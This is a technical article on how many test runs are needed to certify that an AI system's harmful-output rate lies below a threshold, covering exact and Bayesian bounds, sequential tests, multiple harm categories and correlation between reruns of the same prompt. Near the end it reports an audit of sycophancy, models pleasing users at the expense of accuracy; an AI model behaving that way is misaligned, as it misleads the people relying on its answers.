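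He also examined the effect of widening an approximate interval until it has 95% coverage. With 1,000 to 1,500 observations, the Jeffreys interval needs a nominal level of about 96% to reach that coverage. In one of his examples, the exact interval needs 186 fewer observations than the widened interval for the same width. More generally, Garthwaite and colleagues point out that the exact interval is the shortest on average among equal-tailed methods that guarantee coverage. Another method is therefore unlikely to provide the same guarantee with fewer observations.

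Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, recommend constructing exact two-sided intervals by inverting a single two-sided test, which is less conservative than combining two one-sided tests and so gives shorter intervals. This doesn't help with certification, which needs only an upper bound on the harmful-output rate.

Exact intervals are barely conservative when used for a zero-failure certificate. With 299 runs, a system exactly at the 1% threshold passes 4.95% of the time, which falls short of the allowed 5% only because the number of runs must be whole. Their reputation for being too conservative is deserved at other true rates and in two-sided use.

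A better objection is that the guarantee is exact only if the data are exactly binomial. Thulin thinks exact methods make most sense when they are, and accepts that under an imperfect model even a minimum-coverage guarantee is approximate. Runs of a language model may well not be independent. Kaur notes that correlation between prompts makes a clean result more likely for a given harmful-output rate, so it makes false certification more likely. A tester who is worried about that has no reason to start with a false-certification rate of 6.8%.

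In *Much Ado About Almost Nothing* (2012), Looney and McCracken compared eight methods using data from a dentist who had tested whether dental devices interfere with an implanted neurostimulator, which sends electrical pulses to nerves. The dentist saw no failures in 70 trials. The methods gave 95% upper limits on the failure rate from 3.2% to 5.8%, with Wilson's at 3.7% and the exact limit at 4.2%. Looney and McCracken preferred the exact limit, partly because it was moderate in size and had a simple formula for the number of trials needed.

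The 3.2% came from the mid-P method, a compromise between exact and approximate methods that counts only half the probability of the observed result when calculating a tail probability. Agresti and Coull consider it reasonable when p may be very close to zero, and Garthwaite and colleagues show that, at the usual confidence levels, its average coverage within each tooth of the sawtooth coverage curve is at least the nominal level. With no failures, though, halving the probability means solving ½(1 − U)^n = α, which is the same as using the exact bound with twice the error level. The budget for a 1% threshold falls to 230 runs, and a system at the threshold passes 9.9% of the time.

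### The Bayesian budgets

A Bayesian tester starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results. The system passes if the updated distribution gives at least a 95% probability that p is below θ.

The usual priors are beta distributions with two parameters, a and b, which Thulin describes as imaginary observations added to the data, here a failures and b harmless runs. The uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, has a = b = 1. With this prior, the probability that p is above θ after n clean runs is (1 − θ)^(n + 1). This has the same form as the exact formula with one extra run, so the budget at 1% is 298 instead of 299. Thulin shows more generally that removing the prior's contribution from the uniform-prior limits gives the exact limits.

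The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, is another standard choice for someone who claims to know little about p. Counting half an imaginary failure instead of one cuts the budget at 1% by more than a third, to 191 runs. As that count approaches zero, so does the budget.

| Method (one-sided 95%) | Clean runs needed for a 1% threshold | Chance that a system at exactly 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 299 | 4.95% |
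| Uniform prior | 298 | 5.00% |
| Wilson | 268 | 6.8% |
| Mid-P | 230 | 9.9% |
| Cai's corrected bound | 203 | 13.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 191 | 14.7% |

The Jeffreys budget is smaller because its prior puts more probability on very low rates. It assigns a 6.4% probability to rates below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior, and a 2% probability to rates below 0.1%, compared with 0.1%. It assigns just as much probability to rates close to 100%, but a few failure-free runs are enough to rule those out.

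If the true rates of the systems tested followed the Jeffreys prior, about 5% of those that had 191 clean runs would have rates of 1% or more. The calculation is therefore correct under that prior, whereas the exact bound's guarantee holds for any system, including one at exactly 1%. The calculation can mislead when the prior doesn't match the systems. In the earlier group of 1,000 systems, 900 fail 1% of the time and 100 fail 0.1% of the time. If certification required 191 clean runs, about 132 unsafe systems and 83 safe ones would pass, so 61% of the certificates would be wrong, compared with 37% if it required 300.

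The uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it assumes an average failure rate of 50% and a 99% probability that the system's rate is above the 1% threshold. Few people believe that about a modern chatbot answering ordinary questions. The uniform prior's sample budget is close to the exact method's because this pessimism happens to have about the same effect as requiring a worst-case guarantee.

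Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to choosing priors this way. They note that supposedly uninformative priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no event has occurred, and argue that "it is better to be candid than conservative". On their view, the analyst should base the prior on real knowledge and then use the full posterior distribution, since a deliberately cautious 95% bound may lead to a worse decision when someone later relies on it.

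The upper bound on a model's failure rate can be a poor basis for choosing which of two models to deploy. Suppose the current model is known to fail in 0.5% of runs, and its replacement has just completed 299 runs without a failure. The replacement's exact upper bound is 1.0%, so anyone who treats the bound as its failure rate will keep the current model. Yet under the uniform prior, there is a 78% probability that the replacement's rate is below 0.5%.

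If a certificate uses a candid prior, though, someone has to decide whose knowledge goes into it. A developer could argue that experience with earlier versions justifies adding 100 imaginary harmless runs to the uniform prior. The budget for a 1% threshold would then fall from 298 real runs to 198, and the certificate would depend on how similar the new version is to the old ones. A developer with good evidence of that similarity should publish it, along with the prior and the resulting probability. The pass or fail decision is better based on the exact bound, which doesn't need a prior.

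## What happens to the budget when a failure appears or testing stops early?

One failure in 299 runs raises the exact upper bound from 1.0% to 1.6%, so the system can't be certified at a 1% threshold. Testers can choose a longer plan that allows a few failures, but they must do so before seeing any results. Rerunning, extending or stopping a test without having planned for it can raise the chance of false certification well above 5%.

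The zero-failure plan often rejects systems whose true rate is below the threshold but not far below it. A system needs a true rate of 0.075% or lower, about a thirteenth of the threshold, to have an 80% chance of passing 299 runs.

### Plans that allow failures

Wilson's upper bound is below θ when the observed rate is more than z standard errors below θ, using the standard error at θ itself. Multiplying through by n turns this into a limit on the number of failures:

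k < nθ − z√(nθ(1 − θ))

Here nθ is the expected number of failures for a system exactly at the threshold, and the square root is the standard deviation of that number. With 1,000 runs and θ = 1%, these are 10 and 3.15. At 95% one-sided confidence, k must be below 10 − 1.645 × 3.15 = 4.8, so the plan allows up to four failures.

The exact version of this test replaces U with the threshold θ in the binomial sum that defines the exact bound. The sum is then the probability that a system with a failure rate of θ would produce k or fewer failures. A system with k failures passes if this probability is below α.

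Most software calculates the exact bound as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to accept or reject control software from vendors who won't reveal how it works.

The table gives the smallest budgets for a 1% threshold at α = 0.05. The chances of passing are for the exact budgets.

| Failures allowed | Exact budget | Wilson budget | Chance of passing at 0.5% | Chance of passing at 0.1% |
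|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 268 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 446 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 602 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,024 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 1,917 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Wilson's formula still needs fewer runs only because it allows more false certifications, but the excess shrinks as the plans get longer. A system with a harmful-output rate of exactly 1% passes Wilson's zero-failure plan 6.8% of the time and the 12-failure plan about 5.5% of the time.

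If a system's harmful-output rate is half the threshold, the smallest exact plan that gives it an 80% chance of passing takes 1,941 runs, 6.5 times as many as the zero-failure plan, and allows 12 failures. A developer who expects a rate near 0.1% doesn't need that many, because allowing one failure raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92% and adds only 174 runs to the zero-failure plan.

A pass is also more informative under the longer plan. A system with a 0.5% harmful-output rate is 4.5 times as likely to pass as one at 1% under the zero-failure plan, and 16 times as likely under the 12-failure plan. A regulator who initially considered those two rates equally likely would have much better reason to trust a certificate from the 12-failure plan.

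Krishnamoorthy and Peng give a quick approximation for the number of runs, which here gives 1,990 instead of 1,941. They recommend finding the exact number by searching upward from a small n, because the chance of passing rises and falls as n grows. If testers extend the 1,941-run plan to 2,063 runs, it still allows only 12 failures, and the chance that a system with a 0.5% failure rate passes drops from 82% to 76%. At 2,064 runs, the plan allows 13 failures and that chance rises to 84%.

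### Reruns, extensions and early stopping

Suppose a tester runs a batch of 299 samples, sees a failure, and tries again with a fresh batch. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% has a 4.95% chance of passing each batch with no failures. Allowing up to three attempts raises its chance of passing to 1 − (1 − 0.0495)³ ≈ 14%. If the report mentions only the clean batch, readers can't tell that earlier batches failed.

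If the tester wants three attempts, the plan can divide the 5% error level among them. Each batch then needs 408 clean runs.

Counting all the data doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the tester sees one failure in the first 299 runs, adds another 299, and finds no more. One failure in 598 runs would pass comfortably under a plan fixed at 598. But the system would also have passed if the first 299 runs had produced no failures, so the total chance of passing a system with a true failure rate of 1% is 5.7%.

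The error grows with every extra opportunity. Suppose a tester calculates the exact bound after each run and stops as soon as it falls below 1%. The bound can first do so at 299 runs with no failures, at 473 with one, and so on through the exact budgets:

| Runs so far | Failures allowed | Chance that a 1% system has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
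| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 12.8% |

With no limit on the number of runs, the system is certain to pass eventually. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites this as the general result for anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value.

Stopping early because a system has already failed can't produce a false certificate. Under the zero-failure plan, a tester can stop at the first failure, which reduces the average number of runs from 299 to 95 for a system with a true harmful-output rate of 1%.

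*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tests whether models know Australian clinical rules, shows how hard it is to get every detail of a stopping rule right. Before testing any model, Epstein decided that the best model would pass if its whole Wilson interval was above a set accuracy and fail if the whole interval was below it. Otherwise, the result would be undecided and the benchmark would need more questions. The best model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, giving an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%.

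Epstein raised the bar from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results, but the interval includes both figures, so the verdict is undecided either way. The rule also sets no maximum number of questions. Epstein acknowledges that checking the results again each time the benchmark grows would inflate the error.

### Testing many harm categories

A developer may want separate certificates for several kinds of harm, such as weapons advice, fraud and self-harm. If ten categories each have a true rate of exactly 1%, and each gets its own 299-run test, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

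The Bonferroni correction divides the error level by the number of tests. With ten categories, each test uses α = 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the zero-failure budget is ln 0.005 / ln 0.99 = 527.2, or 528 runs. The total rises from 2,990 runs to 5,280. This keeps the chance of issuing any false certificate to at most 5%, even if the results in different categories are correlated.

The correction isn't necessary if the only claim is that every category is below 1% and the system must pass all ten tests to get a certificate. If that claim is false, at least one category is unsafe, and that category has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. But a safe system with a rate of 0.1% in every category passes all ten 299-run tests only 5% of the time, so the plan needs to allow some failures in each category.

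Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni with fewer runs. It first tests the category with the strongest evidence at α/10, then the next at α/9, and so on until one doesn't pass. Testers who expect no failures could plan budgets that fall from 528 runs for the first category to 299 for the last, or 4,490 in total. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after a change, uses Holm's method for suites of test scenarios.

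Another option is to fix the order of the categories in advance, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that doesn't pass. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) does this when choosing how early to stop a model's reasoning, starting with the most cautious setting. For ten harm categories the budget stays at 2,990 runs, but one unlucky failure in the first category would leave the other nine without certificates.

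The same problem arises when developers test several versions of a system and keep one that passes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) fixes the list of candidate prompts before anyone reads the certification data and applies the Bonferroni correction to the whole list, including prompts developers later discard. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studies thresholds for accepting a model's written reasoning. At a 10% error limit and 90% confidence, comparing 20 candidate thresholds raises the number of examples required, with no failures, from 22 to 51.

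### Tests designed to stop early

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets testers check the evidence after every run. They choose the threshold, here 1%, and a lower rate at which the system ought to pass, such as 0.5%. A running score starts at 1. After each run, they multiply it by how much more likely the result is at 0.5% than at 1%:

- clean run: multiply by 0.995/0.99 = 1.00505
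- failure: multiply by 0.005/0.01 = 0.5

The system passes if the score reaches 1/α = 20. Testers stop without certifying it if the score falls to 0.2, so a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has at most a 20% chance of being denied a certificate. Each clean run adds 0.00504 to the natural log of the score and each failure subtracts 0.693, so it takes about 138 clean runs to make up for one failure. A system that never fails passes after 595 runs.

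Zhou and colleagues use betting to explain why testers can safely check this score repeatedly. The score is like the money of a gambler who bets that the harmful-output rate is below 1%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because 0.99 × 1.00505 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses money on average. Someone who starts with 1 unit and makes only fair or losing bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. A score with this property is called an e-process, and the 5% guarantee holds whenever testers stop.

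Against the fixed 12-failure plan, which always takes 1,941 runs if testers complete it, Wald's test performs as follows:

| True rate | Chance of passing, fixed plan | Chance of passing, Wald's test | Average runs, Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 690 |
| 0.5% | 82% | 85% | 1,460 |
| 1% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 850 |

The test needs about 64% fewer runs for a very safe system and 25% fewer for one whose harmful-output rate is half the threshold. The average number of runs peaks at about 1,650, for systems with rates near 0.65%. A single test can take many more, so testers should set a maximum number of runs and return "unresolved" if they reach it. This doesn't raise the chance of false certification.

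Choosing a smaller lower rate shortens a clean test but makes each failure harder to make up. With 0.1% instead of 0.5%, a clean test passes after 332 runs, but each failure takes about 254 clean runs to make up. With a lower rate of zero, a clean test passes after 299 runs, but a single failure reduces the score to zero permanently. The zero-failure plan is therefore the extreme case of Wald's test in which the lower rate is zero.

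Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* proposes Wald's sequential test for agents that should succeed at least 90% of the time, and tests that rate against 80%. The paper gives a fixed budget of 109 trials, and sequential averages of about 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has become worse. Wald's formulas give close to the first average for these settings, but about 54 for the second. In the paper, α limits the chance of a false alarm about a good agent, while β, set to 10% in this example, is the chance of passing a bad one. For certification, the 5% limit should instead apply to the chance of passing a bad system.

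*agent-risk* (2026), which examines how many live tests an agent needs after a change, derives the minimum number of tests needed to certify that the agent's rate of harm is below a limit. Wald-type sequential tests approach that minimum as the permitted error levels fall, so a different stopping rule could improve on them only slightly.

### Confidence sequences

Wald's test gives a yes-or-no result for one threshold. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, and there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage only if the number of queries is chosen in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to build confidence sequences for language-model evaluations, so that testers can also choose which examples to label as they go.

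The choice of formula makes an enormous difference for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limits at this distance on either side of the observed rate:

√( ln(2 · log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the allowed chance of error. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible variance, that of a system that fails half the time, so it does not use the low variance of rare events. Another approach replaces the single lower rate in Wald's test with an average over all rates from 0 to 1. Its interval contains every candidate rate whose score stays below 20.

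| Method | Runs to certify 1% with no failures | Runs with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed exact plan | 299 | 473, if the plan allowed one |
| Wald's test, lower rate 0.1% | 332 | 587 |
| Wald's test, lower rate 0.5% | 595 | 734 |
| Sequence averaging over all rates | 984 | 1,262 |
| Hoeffding sequence, δ = 5% | about 32,300 | about 32,500 |

A confidence sequence can be worth the extra samples when nobody has settled on a threshold, or when several people will use the data for different decisions. For one certificate at a known threshold, Wald's test is the better choice. The Hoeffding sequence is hard to justify at a 1% threshold.

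In other problems, methods that let testers stop at any time can perform only modestly worse than fixed-sample methods. *CITE* (2026) certifies which answer a language model gives most often. On real model outputs, it issued certificates at most 8.7 percentage points less often than a fixed-sample method that isn't valid if testers stop early.

Some stopping rules are not designed for certification. The software in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) ends a test once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough, but the paper describes this width as a precision target, not a guarantee of accuracy. With a uniform prior and no failures, a 97% interval shrinks to 5 percentage points after about 80 runs. Its upper limit is then still about 5%, so the test has stopped far too soon to certify a 1% threshold.

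### Decision rules fixed in advance

Several papers from 2026 set a decision rule before testing and include a third verdict for weak evidence. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for approving AI systems, counts a claim as supported only if the upper bound is at or below a threshold set beforehand. Otherwise the claim may be unresolved, which a decision-maker must never treat as safe. It is a specification that nobody has yet validated in practice.

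In *RUBRICWORLD*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) test edits to an AI grader's instructions and separate two reasons for withholding approval. They mark an edit "unsupported" if the sample is too small to pass even with perfect results, and reject it if the sample is large enough but the results aren't good enough. The same distinction would help readers of safety reports, since 200 clean runs miss a 1% threshold because the sample is too small, while 300 runs with ten failures miss it because there are too many failures.

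A plan also has to cover unfinished tests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) registered a decision rule for eight combinations of model and setting. If only four are complete, the paper must report the hypothesis as formally inconclusive, and the researchers may not write a new rule covering fewer combinations after seeing the results.

İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, carried out the whole process for a safety-related error rate. A language model suggested how to connect sensors in a machine, and separate software decided which suggestions to release. İşcan set a 5% limit on wrong releases before the test tasks existed, had isolated agents write the tasks without access to the release software or the plan, and applied the rule once. None of the 83 releases was wrong, which gave an exact upper bound of 3.5%, so the claim was supported.

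To guard against evidence from too few machine designs, the rule would have made the verdict inconclusive if fewer than two-thirds of the 24 designs had produced a release, or if one design had produced more than a fifth of all releases. Even so, the software later made one wrong release in 146 outside the benchmark. That result alone would still give an upper bound of about 3.2% on the wrong-release rate, but İşcan did not extend the original claim to the new tasks.

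When a test can end as "unresolved", a low error level doesn't guarantee that most of the certificates issued are correct. Balaji shows that the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as the error level divided by the chance of issuing one. If a procedure with a 5% error level issues certificates in only 5% of tests, all of them could be wrong without violating the guarantee. In Balaji's simulations, the standard method gave a wrong certificate in at most 0.3% of all tests, but in one setting 69% of the few certificates it issued were wrong.

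A preregistered rule can also be so strict that a good system has little chance of passing. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) planned to check a sample of labels by hand before an experiment on training code models. The check failed when evidence overturned 6 of 20 labels, and Zhang later found that this failure was predictable from the numbers in the signed plan. The revised plan requires a published calculation for every future check, showing at least an 80% chance of passing if the labels are sound. By that standard, a developer who expects a harmful-output rate of 0.5% should not commit to the 299-run plan for a 1% threshold.

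## Are repeated runs of the same prompts independent trials?

Repeated runs are independent trials for a claim about the prompts tested, but not for a claim about prompts in general. Suppose testers run 30 prompts ten times each and see no harmful outputs. If the claim covers only those 30 prompts, all 300 runs count, and the testers can certify an average harmful-output rate below 1% at the usual 5% error level. If the claim covers a wider population from which they drew the 30 prompts at random, the chance of false certification could be as high as 74%, because the sample may have missed the prompts that cause harm.

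### A fixed set of prompts

Some prompts fail more often than others, so runs of different prompts are not identical trials, but they can still be independent. The software draws new random numbers for every run, so someone who already knew each prompt's failure rate would learn nothing about one run from the result of another.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked whether runs in the same session are independent, using records of a small Llama model answering 500 maths problems, 256 times each in five separate sessions. If something about a session affected all its runs, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions more than chance would explain. The correlation between runs due to such session effects was about 0.0007, small enough to ignore in most tests.

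Unequal rates don't weaken the zero-failure test. Suppose the set has J prompts and testers run each one m times, so n = Jm. Prompt i fails with probability p_i, and p̄ is the average of these rates. The geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean, so

[∏(1 − p_i)]^(1/J) ≤ (1/J) · Σ(1 − p_i) = 1 − p̄

Raising both sides to the power n gives

∏(1 − p_i)^m ≤ (1 − p̄)^n

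The left side is the actual chance of a test with no failures, and the right side is what that chance would be if every run failed with the same probability p̄. If a set's average failure rate is 1% or more, a test of at least 299 runs will therefore show no failures at most 5% of the time, however unevenly the failures are spread.

For example, suppose one of ten prompts fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, so the average failure rate is 1%. With 30 runs of each prompt, the chance of no failures is 0.9^30 = 4.2%, compared with 4.9% if all ten prompts had a 1% rate. If instead one prompt in a hundred always fails, running every prompt once is enough to find the failure.

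Wassily Hoeffding proved a more general result in 1956 that covers plans allowing some failures. For n runs with an average failure rate of p̄, the chance of k or fewer failures is at most the binomial chance with the same average rate, provided k is no larger than np̄ − 1. The exact plans for a 1% threshold meet this condition. For example, the plan that allows 12 failures has 1,941 runs, so a prompt set with an average failure rate of 1% or more would produce at least 19.4 expected failures, and 12 is below the resulting limit of 18.4.

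The proof assumes that testers run every prompt the same number of times. If they run a safe prompt 100 times and a risky one once, the bound applies to an average in which the safe prompt has 100 times the weight of the risky one. Unequal numbers are fine if they match the weights in the claim and the testers choose them in advance.

### A wider population of prompts

A certificate for a fixed set of prompts is of limited use to most people, who will send other prompts. In the extreme case, testers could run one harmless prompt 299 times and correctly certify that its failure rate is below 1%.

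*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to harmful-output rates. A certificate should state which of the two rates it reports, since a reader can't tell from the number of runs.

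NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that publication, compares the intervals for several models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. The simple formula that treats every question as a random draw gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. This is consistent with the inequality above, in which unequal rates made a fixed-set test stricter.

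For the wider population, unequal rates have the opposite effect and make a clean test more likely. The population's average includes bad prompts that the testers may never draw, whereas they run every prompt in a fixed set. Rerunning the prompts they did draw doesn't help them find the ones they missed.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the population view to language-model evaluations in general. He treats the questions as drawn from an unseen "super-population" and splits the uncertainty into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Rerunning the same questions reduces only the second part.

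### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Let p now be the average failure rate in the population. Testers draw a prompt at random and run it twice. Given the prompt, the runs are independent, so both fail with probability p_i². Averaged over prompts, that is p² + Var(p_i), where Var(p_i) is the variance of the failure rate from prompt to prompt. Two runs of different prompts would both fail with probability p². The extra term is the covariance of two runs that share a prompt, and dividing it by the variance of a single run gives the intraclass correlation:

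ρ = Var(p_i) / [p(1 − p)]

If every prompt has the same failure rate, ρ is 0. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, ρ is 1.

When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a prompt that failed on one run will fail on the next. The exact chance is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 20.8% when p = 1% and ρ = 0.2. Testers can therefore roughly estimate ρ by rerunning prompts that failed in an earlier one-run-per-prompt test and counting how often they fail again.

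The design effect follows from adding up the variances. The number of failures in m runs of one prompt has m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), so its variance is

m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With independent runs it would be m · p(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in which people in the same household give similar answers. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, which for one prompt is

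m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The effective number of independent runs, m/(mρ + 1 − ρ), never exceeds 1/ρ, because the denominator is always at least mρ. With ρ = 0.2, ten runs of a prompt are equivalent to 3.6 independent runs, a hundred are equivalent to 4.8, and no number of runs is equivalent to more than five. Bay and Yearick call this limit the correlation ceiling and note that about 1/ρ runs are enough to reach half of it.

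Lowering the sampling temperature makes reruns less informative. At temperature 0, if the output is identical each time, each prompt either always fails or never does, so ρ = 1 and reruns add no information. Miller gives the example of true/false questions whose success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Unlimited reruns can cut the variance per question to 1/12, but at temperature 0 it stays at 1/4. He advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because that also changes the behaviour being tested.

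A fixed set is the limiting case of a sample from a population. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses a standard survey formula in which the variance between sources, such as templates or code repositories, shrinks by the fraction of sources that testers include. If they include every source, that part of the variance disappears. For example, a company that tests all 40 of its approved templates has no sampling error from the choice of templates.

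### How many prompts a clean test needs

The design effect corrects the variance, but a zero-failure certificate depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about how the failure rate varies across prompts. A common choice is the beta distribution, which gives a beta-binomial model for the failure counts. With parameters a and b, the average rate is a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

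For an average rate of 1% and ρ = 0.2, a + b must be 4, so a = 0.04 and b = 3.96. The chance that one prompt produces no failures in m runs is

(b/(a + b)) · ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) · … · ((b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1))

For one run this is 0.99. For ten runs it is (3.96/4) × (4.96/5) × … × (12.96/13) = 0.947, whereas ten independent runs would give 0.904. If testers draw J prompts independently, the chance that all of them are clean is this number to the power J. The table shows how badly 300 clean runs can mislead when they come from too few prompts:

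| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Chance that a system at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 5 | 12% |
| 30 | 10 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 67% |
| 1 | 300 | 84% |

With ten runs per prompt, keeping the probability of false certification to at most 5% requires 0.947^J ≤ 0.05, where J is the number of prompts, so at least 56 prompts are needed. With a hundred runs per prompt, 23 prompts are enough.

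A popular shortcut is to calculate the effective sample size and require it to be at least 299. For ten runs per prompt, the design effect is 2.8, so the shortcut asks for 299 × 2.8/10 = 83.7, or 84 prompts. This is half as many again as the beta-binomial answer:

| Runs per prompt | Prompts, beta-binomial | Total runs, beta-binomial | Prompts, design-effect shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
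| 2 | 166 | 332 | 180 |
| 10 | 56 | 560 | 84 |
| 100 | 23 | 2,300 | 63 |

The two methods disagree because rare failures cluster in a minority of prompts. With a hundred runs per prompt, a system at the threshold averages one failure per prompt, but 87% of the prompts produce none and the others average about eight. This clustering makes the estimated rate very noisy, which the design effect correctly reflects. But a system fails a zero-failure test at its first failure, so the result is the same whether a bad prompt fails once or eight times.

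Rerunning prompts more times also helps find those that rarely fail. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. In this model, a hundred runs of a prompt without a failure provide as much evidence for certification as 13.5 independent runs. This can exceed the ceiling of 1/ρ = 5 because that ceiling applies only to estimating the rate. Bay and Yearick restrict the ceiling in the same way, noting that the chance of at least one success depends on the whole distribution of rates, not just ρ.

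Kaur also calls the shortcut a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model. Kaur adds that the exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size usually isn't a whole number.

The beta-binomial budget can still be too small, because populations with the same average failure rate and the same ρ can have very different distributions. Suppose 4.8% of prompts fail 20.8% of the time and the rest never fail. The average is still 1% and ρ is still 0.2, but there are no low-rate prompts that extra reruns would reveal. This population needs 68 prompts at ten runs each, or 61 at a hundred. The beta-binomial budgets are 56 and 23 prompts, and a tester who used them would falsely certify this population 8.3% and 32% of the time, respectively.

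An error in ρ is just as serious. If ρ is 0.5 instead of 0.2, a system with a 1% harmful-output rate has a 19% chance of passing the plan with 56 prompts and ten runs per prompt, even if the beta distribution is right.

Only the 299-prompt budget avoids these assumptions. A prompt that produces no harmful output over several runs must have produced none on the first, so for a system with a 1% harmful-output rate, the chance of drawing such a prompt is at most 99%, whatever the shape of the distribution. If testers draw 299 prompts independently and none fails, the risk of false certification is therefore at most 5%, for any ρ and any number of reruns.

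### When a new prompt costs more than a rerun

Reruns are attractive because somebody has to write and check each new prompt, while rerunning an old one takes only computing time and a label. Suppose a prompt costs A and a run costs B. Testing J prompts m times each costs J(A + Bm), and the variance of the estimated rate is

p(1 − p) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / J

For a fixed total cost, J is proportional to 1/(A + Bm). The best m therefore minimizes

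(A + Bm) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on m. Bρm grows with m and A(1 − ρ)/m shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

m = √( (A/B) · (1 − ρ)/ρ )

With ρ = 0.2, the square root is 2√(A/B). If a prompt costs $5 and a run costs 20 cents, ten runs per prompt is best. If the prompts are free, the formula gives zero, so in practice each prompt gets one run.

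This formula is for estimating a rate. For a zero-failure certificate, the beta-binomial budgets at the same prices are:

| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | $1,555 |
| 10 | 56 | $392 |
| 20 | 40 | $360 |
| 100 | 23 | $575 |

The cost is lowest near 20 runs per prompt, but the saving over ten runs is small and depends on the beta distribution. For the population with only two kinds of prompt, about ten runs per prompt costs the least, at $476, so ten seems the safer choice. The cheaper plans rely on assumptions about ρ and the shape of the distribution instead of a guarantee. If the certificate matters, $1,555 is a reasonable price for keeping that guarantee.

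Bay and Yearick suggest estimating a benchmark average with about 1/ρ runs per problem and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Their rule doesn't include a separate cost for adding a problem. At ρ = 0.2 it gives five runs per problem, which is the best number when adding a problem costs about six times as much as a run.

### How large is the correlation in practice?

Published measurements of ρ range from almost nothing to about three-quarters, and few of them concern rare harmful outputs.

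The closest example to a safety test is an audit of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight versions of Google's Gemini 350 adversarial prompts, with either no safety instructions, a simple instruction or a longer set of reasoning steps. One of the eight versions was also the main judge, scoring the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171. With about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15, so the 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

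Keough originally calculated the confidence intervals as though all the responses were independent, and he estimates that this made them about 2.3 times too narrow. The main differences between model generations remained significant after he allowed for shared prompts. His value of ρ shouldn't be used directly in a certification plan, because it comes from responses by different models given different instructions, which probably have less in common than reruns of one system. He also measured an average score from 1 to 5 rather than a failure rate.

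*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, collected 20 responses per prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which examines errors in the notes that an AI agent writes for itself, ran 36 facts ten times each. The correlation between runs of the same fact was only 0.077, but it still raised the number of runs needed for one comparison from 97 to 164 per group.

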